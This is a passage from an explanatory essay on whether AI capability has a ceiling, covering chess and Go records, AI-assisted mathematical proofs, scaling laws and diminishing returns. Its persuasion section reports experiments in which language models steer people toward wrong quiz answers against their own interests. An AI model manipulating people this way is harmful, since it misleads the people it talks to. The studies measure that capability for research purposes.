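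| Game | Beginner level | Best human level | Time to cross the human range | Progress after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | 13 years, ending in a solution |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years | at least 14 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years | at least 3 years |

Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. They gained about 43 rating points a year as they rose from 800 to 2902, and about 47 a year from there to 3558. That last rating is 676 points above Carlsen's record, which implies an expected score of about 98% against a player at his peak rating. Carlsen's record is almost exactly as far above 2200, which AI Impacts gives as professional level, and about twice as far above an average player's 1500. The programs' ratings come mainly from games against one another, so the exact gap between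 them and people is uncertain.

Nobody knows the rating of a perfect chess player, but there are signs that the best programs are getting closer to it. They now draw so many of their games from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments use unbalanced openings instead. Suppose that perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, and that a program draws a share *d* of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player's lead in Elo points is then

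$$400 \log_{10}\left(\frac{2-d}{d}\right)$$

A program that draws half its games against a perfect player and loses the rest is 191 Elo points below that player, while one that draws 90% and loses the rest is only 35 points below. But frequent draws between two programs do not prove that either would draw with a perfect player, since both may miss the same winning moves.

The program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100 that October, which implies a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months. The new version had learned entirely by playing against itself, yet it surpassed everything people had worked out about Go over more than two thousand years.

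### How wide the human range is

In games, machines took decades to get from poor human play to the best human play, so AI Impacts concluded that the human range is large compared with the space below it. Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein implies instead that machines should cross the human range quickly. AI Impacts drew most of its evidence from board games and did not try to estimate how much space there is above the human range.

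Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's line convincing, partly because of Go. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a huge head start, and 19 years later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Alexander changed his mind after seeing Grace's longer records. He suggested one explanation in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. People might be bad at chess because the brain evolved for other things and can play it only in a roundabout way, like a child with a powerful gaming computer who has to build a calculator out of *Minecraft* blocks. But brains did evolve for seeing and steering, and self-driving cars seemed at the time to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

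Alexander also considered whether machines might be far above us in some parts of a task and far below in others, with an average that happens to fall in the human range. He thought this was often true but was surprised that it happened so regularly. In the end he took seriously the idea that the human range is immense, so that Einstein might be as far above an ordinary person as that person is above a mouse. That would give us more time before machines overtake us. But it would also mean that evolution covered an enormous distance quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

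Both writers may have inferred too much from the crossing times, which depend on how fast programs were improving as well as on the width of the range. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that early chess programs examined every line of play to a fixed depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much computation. If computers double in speed every two years, they need about ten years to become that much faster. Later programs saved a lot of time by ignoring bad moves, but much of the 49-year crossing still reflects the slow growth of computing power.

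Machines have improved much faster at mathematics than they did at chess. In 2020 the leading language model usually failed to add two five-digit numbers correctly. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), a language model first settled a somewhat famous open problem in May 2026, and the most famous one was solved exactly six months later. So machines don't always take decades to cross the human range, as they did at chess.

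### The proofs of 2026

That problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Primes become rarer among larger numbers at a known average rate, and the hypothesis is that their distribution never strays far from it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model, Claude. He published 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof passed the Lean community's checks by the next day.

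Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of the work, which took about six weeks and began with an idea that OpenAI published on 6 October. Alpöge had seen two different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier relative of the hypothesis. One ingredient of that method has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. To replace it, Claude proposed a chain of theta lifts, which are constructions from another part of number theory. The chain gets longer as the numbers get larger, and for primes up to a million it would have about a thousand links.

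Experts can't yet say much about the ideas in the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's outline doesn't make sense to specialists, and that the result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have needed his expertise. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a cleaner test, because the machine had less help and people have understood the result. It concerns polynomials in yes-or-no variables whose values always stay between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has degree *d* and is not almost constant, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. The proof shows that this influence is at least roughly 1/*d*<sup>6</sup>, however many variables there are. For degree 3, that is about 1/729.

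This matters for quantum computers because a quantum algorithm that reads its input *T* times corresponds to a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, then the next, and so on until the answer is almost certain. On most random inputs, a quantum computer therefore can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

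Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, and Andris Ambainis posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in about 2008. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that some experts and graduate students built whole research programmes around it, and that an attempted proof in 2019 was wrong. The startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence) announced a solution in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), after running many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model in its own research system. A Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), adds that the system produced a complete proof on the third day and then improved it twice. AI models also wrote the first draft of the paper and the Lean version, which David Turturean of PSI reviewed.

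Four researchers who had earlier solved a special case then worked through the proof. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four main steps and connects each to existing research. Aaronson thinks people would very probably have found a proof themselves given some more years.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved another long-standing conjecture, the local smoothing conjecture of 1991, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the proof, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

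Other results from the same autumn established a limit on how fast a common computation can be. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements, and for sixty years nobody had found a method that needed substantially fewer. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) reports a proof by OpenAI's AI system that about *n*√(log *n*) steps are enough and that no method of the standard kind can use fewer. For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the best human method took about 4.5 times as many steps as the best possible standard method, ignoring constant factors. The proof also means that later systems can't improve much on the AI system's result with a standard method.

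A similar result covers the multiplication of large grids of numbers, or matrices. Aaronson (2026) explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed for an *n* × *n* matrix grows as *n*<sup>9/4</sup>, and even a superintelligence could not lower that exponent. For *n* = 10,000, this means about a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the textbook method, again ignoring constant factors. Some of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, which would have meant 100 million steps.

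### Speed, attempts, breadth or better thought

Comparing three days with 18 years overstates the model's speed advantage, because people worked on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture between other duties, while many copies of the model worked on it at once. Speed is still an advantage, and it extends to checking proofs. OpenAI had a Lean version of its local smoothing proof one day after finding the proof.

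The number of attempts alone could explain a great deal. Suppose each serious attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. A mathematician who makes five attempts in a career has about a 5% chance of solving it, while a system that makes 500 has a 99% chance, even if it is no better at each attempt. Lean makes this strategy practical because it lets a computer discard the failures. We also see mostly the successes. OpenAI released several hundred results on 6 October. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts 372, while Williams counts 706. It is unclear how many other problems OpenAI's models had failed to solve. Aaronson assumed they had tried his conjecture, which was not on the list.

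Selection explains the Riemann hypothesis result less well. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that people had named this problem in advance, whereas one could have suspected that AI's earlier successes were famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Forecasters did not think this one was easy. A week before the announcement, a public forecast still put a proof in 2035, and Terence Tao, the Fields medallist who was in the study of precocious children, had suggested 2050.

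Breadth of knowledge probably matters too. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs, three of them by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, the equivalent of 12 used equally. It also had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%. The evidence is rough, because the sorting relied largely on file names and Zador is not a mathematician. But it fits what experts found in an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, which the number theorist Alexander Dunn called "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

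No person can read the research literature of every field, so an AI system with that breadth exceeds human limits, even if a good mathematician could have had each of its individual thoughts. Zador compares the search for a proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which depended on examining far more positions than a person can.

The AI proofs also show some evidence of new ideas. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages to her husband, Aaronson, which he published on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, she complained that OpenAI's proof was horribly written but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". She still thinks that a proof with a more natural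 code may exist. Yates compares the Riemann proof to Move 37, AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol that baffled professionals until they saw how strong it was.

Speed, repeated attempts and breadth seem enough to explain most of these results, but probably not the new code. The people who read the Aaronson–Ambainis proof could follow it, as Deutsch would expect. In Bostrom's terms, present systems look more like an early collective superintelligence in mathematics than a clear case of a superior kind of thought. This difference hardly matters for the ceiling on what minds can achieve, since the conjectures are proved either way. It matters more for other kinds of work, because 500 attempts are much less useful when nobody can tell which one succeeded.

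### Where people still lead

The same generation of models does worse on ordinary professional work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by checking their own output.

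The Remote Labor Index, which covers a wider range of jobs, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The professionals still did better on most projects, but their lead shrank too quickly to be good evidence of a lasting human advantage.

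AI systems have improved less at judging research ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their answers with experts' judgments. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With 92 pairs, luck alone typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so the test can't show that newer models are worse than the older one. The results do suggest that the skill behind the autumn's proofs has not brought better judgment about which research is worth doing.

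Progress is uneven even within mathematics. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches went beyond what people had achieved, but they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians don't know whether there is a highest possible rank, so they can't tell how close the new record is to a limit.

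A system can also far outperform people at a task and still have a weakness they can exploit. In 2023 a strong American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones, a danger that most human players would have noticed. Another program had discovered the weakness, but Pelrine played without a computer's help.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect this pattern. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but think the abilities it involves can't all be combined into one number without weighting them arbitrarily. On their view, neither a silly mistake nor brilliance at one kind of task can establish whether a system has outstanding general intelligence. Williams similarly suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems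 in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

A system that did better than people at everything that matters to us would score higher overall however we weighted the different abilities. Superintelligence, as usually defined, comes close to that. Present systems greatly exceed the best humans at chess, Go and perhaps proving theorems. The best people still do better than machines at freelance work and judging research, and these tests don't show how far beyond human performance a system could go.

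## Diminishing returns to intelligence

A mind can be far below any ceiling and still gain little from further improvement. Returns may diminish because intelligence gets harder and harder to raise, or because extra intelligence achieves less and less. Either can happen without the other. A machine might be easy to improve and still have no way to speed up a clinical trial, while another might benefit from every small gain even though each one is very hard to make.

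### Growth that slows without stopping

Economists often describe a process that feeds on itself with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here *A* is ability, *dA*/*dt* is how fast it rises, *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* determines how much present ability helps to produce more. If *r* = 1, an AI that becomes twice as able also improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If *r* = 0, ability makes no difference to the pace. If *r* = −1, an AI that becomes twice as able improves only half as fast, because the difficulty of the remaining improvements has grown faster than the AI's ability to find them.

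Under this equation each doubling of ability takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 times as long | 350,000 years |
| 0 | twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 1/2 | 1.4 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
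| 2 | half as long | just under 2 years |

Ability has no upper limit in any of these cases. Even with *r* = −1, it grows roughly as the square root of time, but after a century it would be only 17 times its starting value. With *r* = 2, ability becomes infinite after two years. Ord concludes that the equation must stop fitting reality before then.

A ceiling requires another term. The logistic equation is

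$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where *K* is the level that *A* approaches but never passes. When *A* is 1% of *K*, growth is still 99% as fast as it would be with no ceiling, so measurements at that stage could hardly reveal one. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives an example of the opposite mistake. In 1960 a well-known model of world population, which had fitted the past well, predicted an infinite population in 2026. The actual figure is about eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

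Critics of the intelligence explosion often appeal to series of shrinking gains. Walsh uses one in which each gain is half the previous one, so the total never passes a low limit. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. Its total grows without limit, but very slowly, taking 12,367 steps to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. Only evidence about real improvements can show which series is the better model.

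Walsh also argues that skill at a task is different from skill at improving oneself. Deep learning made computers much better at recognising speech, for instance, but this did nothing to improve deep learning. Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion. The objection is weaker now than in 2016. Ord gives examples of AI systems designing a faster way to multiply matrices (which neural networks do constantly), helping to write the code for new AI systems, and running experiments to improve them.

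In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) tried to show that progress must slow down. He simulated a field of science with 100 possible discoveries, each of which had a random impact and took a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, and each spent a fixed amount of effort on the most valuable discoveries left. On average, the first researcher had an impact of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that discovery gets exponentially harder. On his account, science advances at a steady rate only because the number of scientists grows exponentially, and a self-improving AI with fixed resources would soon stagnate.

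Chollet's numbers don't show an exponential decline. If impact had kept falling by the same factor, the third researcher would have had an impact of 120, not 246. The simulation also had to end in stagnation because it contained a finite number of discoveries, and Chollet accepts that an endless supply would make progress proportional to effort. New fields can open up, as computer science did. He argues that new fields also get harder to find, but he supports this by applying the same finite model to them.

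### Whether ideas get harder to find

Economists have better evidence than simulations. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where *A* is now the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive they are. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because twice as many people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, this is the earlier equation with *r* = 1 − *β*, so any positive *β* rules out steady exponential growth. Only a growing number of researchers can maintain it.

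Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In their 2017 working paper, they report that research effort across the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while progress per unit of effort has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity has also fallen by about 5% a year in work on crop yields, and at a similar rate in work on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. According to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

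Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. He adds that AI researchers would face this difficulty too, because it comes from the problems that remain and not from who works on them.

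However, the chip figures look less discouraging when compared with how much denser chips became. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the working paper, points out that density had risen about 32 million-fold, and finds it unsurprising that doubling it again would take far more people. The number of researchers grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the last. If the researchers were programs running on those chips, and each doubling in density made the chips twice as fast, their effort would rise by 100% with each doubling.

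Ord explains how economists put this idea into Jones's equation. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so *L* = *CA*. With *C* fixed, the exponent becomes

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Growth is faster than exponential whenever *λ* is greater than *β*. If *λ* = 1, the chip figures imply a *β* of about 0.2, so *r* would be about 1.8 and progress would accelerate sharply. For the whole economy, where productivity has risen by only one or two percent a year, *β* is about 3, so *r* would be about −1 and progress would keep slowing even if AI did all the research. Ideas have become harder to find in both cases, so that trend alone doesn't show whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down. The outcome depends on whether AI research is more like chip-making or the economy as a whole.

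Feedback between industries could also offset diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one area of research help others and greater output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to infinite growth within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that better software has about a 50% chance of being able to keep progress accelerating by itself, better chip technology 65% and building more chips 80%. These are judgments rather than measurements, but they show that people who study the question don't consider an explosion certain.

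Human teams may also be a poor guide to *λ*. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) describes a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of players who discussed their moves online. People share their thinking slowly, through speech and writing, so a thousand brains are far less than a thousand times as good as one. Copies of an AI might combine their work more efficiently.

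Thorstad's other main objection is that one slow step can hold up everything else. If a program can do nine tenths of its work instantly but can't speed up the rest, it runs at most ten times as fast. Ord makes a similar point about generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. An AI might redesign the software around it in seconds, but better training takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades.

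In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of their computers in two years. They then need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. In practice, the time each generation takes can't shrink to zero. Ord finds it plausible that it would fall to some minimum while each generation still multiplied ability by the same factor. Progress would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off near a ceiling. Ord warns that progress could be dangerously fast even without an explosion, because a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of advances every year.

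Neither Thorstad nor Walsh denies that machines could surpass humans. Walsh predicted in 2016 that AI would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years, and Thorstad disputes the claim that its intelligence will then quickly grow by several orders of magnitude. Their arguments are mostly about how fast machine intelligence could grow, so they are compatible with a very high upper bound.

### Scaling laws and their floor

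Researchers can measure diminishing returns precisely in language models. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and its error (called the loss) is lower when it gives the correct fragment a higher probability. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who developed the Chinchilla rule, found that the loss followed a formula called a scaling law:

$$\text{loss} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

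*N* is the number of adjustable connections in the network and *D* is the number of text fragments it trains on. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the network and its data grow, so the loss approaches a floor of 1.69. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion connections and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation:

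| Computation relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Amount above the floor | As uncertain as a choice among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 | 6.9 equally likely fragments |
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 0 | 5.4 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation halves the avoidable part of the error, so returns diminish steeply. The law also implies a limit, since no model of this kind could get its error below 1.69. That figure is uncertain because Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated it from the higher errors of models they had trained. Epoch AI later analyzed the same data and estimated the limit at about 1.82.

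The floor limits only how well anything can predict this kind of text. People choose their words with some freedom, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong about the next one. The law doesn't show how hard a problem the model could solve. Suppose a web page gives a very large number and then its prime factors. The author may have started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but to predict them the model has to factor the number, which may be beyond any person or computer today. Learning to predict such pages would be an extraordinary ability, but they are so rare that it would hardly change the average loss. Developers also now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and the floor on text prediction doesn't limit the results of that training.

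Thorstad claims more broadly that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in performance. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But the chess and Go results use Elo ratings, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. He invites his opponents to propose a measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which covers only certain kinds of computer work, is one such measure. Ord notes that it has risen exponentially or perhaps faster.

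Better algorithms also let a given amount of computation do more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers would gain the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in computation every 2.6 years without more chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which is fewer than most outsiders had assumed.

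This evidence weakens any forecast that treats chips as the only source of progress. But companies have also put far more people and computing power into improving algorithms, so improvements may still be getting harder to find. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply, and that algorithms might become 1,000 times as efficient over the same period. Together these would be equivalent to ten million times the computation. By the scaling law above, that would reduce the avoidable error about elevenfold. This is a modest gain on that measure but could be a very large one on others.

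### What the world allows

Chollet later argued that a better brain would achieve little, because the environment already limits what people can do with the brains they have. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his observation that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Chollet credits such achievements to civilisation as a whole. Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself. No person could have reinvented the game alone and beaten the best players, but the program did so in three days.

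More recently, Chollet has described intelligence as a rate of conversion, presumably of experience into skill. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes Chollet's comparison of improving a mind to making a ball rounder, where at some point the ball is so round that any further improvement is marginal. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height but thinks the rest of Chollet's view is mostly wrong.

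One of Yudkowsky's examples shows when Chollet's picture fits. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A simple rule invented in the eighteenth century estimates the chance of heads, after *M* heads and *N* tails, as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After a couple of hundred tosses, the rule gives almost the right answer, so a genius could hardly do better. But if the results repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate settles at a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every toss. How close the rule comes to optimal therefore depends on the environment. To know whether human minds are already close to optimal, we would have to know how many patterns in the world we are missing.

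Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a more detailed account of the limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrowed from economics the idea of marginal returns, meaning what one more unit of something adds, and asked what would hold back a very intelligent machine. He listed five factors:

- Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
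- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have no shortage of clever theories, but they need results from accelerators.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and distrust slow the use of things that already work, such as nuclear power.
- Physical laws set limits that nothing can pass.

Amodei expects that intelligence will eventually overcome all of these factors except physical law, because a clever enough researcher can design faster experiments, get more from existing data or persuade people to change a rule. Biologists knew about bacteria's CRISPR system for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool, largely because no one had thought of doing so. Amodei predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which is about ten times faster. He imagined millions of copies of the AI,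 each thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed, so even his optimistic forecast assumes strongly diminishing returns.

Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University (Benjamin, not Charles), lists three things that determine how much AI can accelerate a field: the share of the research tasks that it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks hold up the work. In the simplest case, where tasks follow one another and AI does a share *s* of the work *g* times as fast, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

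$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g}$$

In September 2026 MIT Sloan described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula implies that coding was about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This calculation is rough, because 180% was the largest effect and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. Downloads didn't keep pace either, perhaps because people have only so much time for new programs.

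The result shows what happens when AI speeds up one task and people still do the rest. A more capable AI could also test the software, fix it and decide what to build, which would raise *s*. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, AI research might speed up fiftyfold. By the same formula, this assumes that only about 2% of the work would have to wait for something other than the researchers' thinking. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that the true share is often much larger.

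### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that on some tasks, little improvement over trained people is possible, no matter how much of the work a machine does. Their two examples, forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests, are useful because researchers can test them.

Forecasting has a natural measure, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event really has a probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

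$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

A better forecaster can reduce the second part to zero, but no forecaster can reduce the first part, which is 0.09 for events with a 90% chance.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of people and language models on questions about future events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 after adjustment for question difficulty, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). A well-calibrated forecaster who was always 91% sure would score about 0.08, and one who was always 89% sure would score about 0.10. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

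Narayanan and Kapoor predict that machines will not do *meaningfully* better than trained people, so a model would have to move well ahead, not just catch up, to refute them. The benchmark can't show how much room there is to do so, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Those probabilities also depend on what information a forecaster has. An election may look like a coin toss to someone who has read the polls, while someone who has noticed a consistent error in them may have reason to favor one candidate. A mind that found better evidence could therefore lower the unavoidable error.

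The evidence on persuasion is mixed. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) compared messages by 24 language models in an experiment with nearly 26,000 Americans. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth their size or smaller. Most of the difference came from whether a model could write a coherent message on the subject, which the leading models already did almost perfectly. The task itself looks like it sets a limit on persuasion, but that limit may apply only to what anyone can achieve with one short message.

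Models have done better in conversations. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a partner tried by text to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68% of the time and human partners, who earned a bonus for success, about 60%. Because participants were paid for correct answers, those who accepted a wrong one acted slightly against their own interests. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. However, the human partners were ordinary participants in an online study, not trained persuaders, and losing a quiz bonus is much less serious than losing one's savings.

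### Chess with fewer pieces

In ordinary chess, the best programs are so strong that the size of their lead hardly affects the result. Odds games, in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces or gives up some moves, show how much an advantage in skill is worth against an advantage in resources.

In January 2016 the program Komodo played four handicap games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best chess players in the world. Nakamura started three of them with an extra pawn or a similar advantage, and all three were drawn. He started the other with four free moves, and Komodo won. But in 2020, when Komodo had to start without a knight, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat it five games to one. Komodo was far stronger than any person, but at that time it could make up for only a small disadvantage in material, not a larger one.

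The limit was partly in the program. Komodo chose moves as if its opponent would reply almost perfectly, and against perfect play a program that starts without a knight loses whatever it does. Versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since been trained specifically for odds games. They avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated so that a human opponent has more chances to make mistakes, and they have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. When people have longer to think, they make fewer mistakes, and the extra knight matters more.
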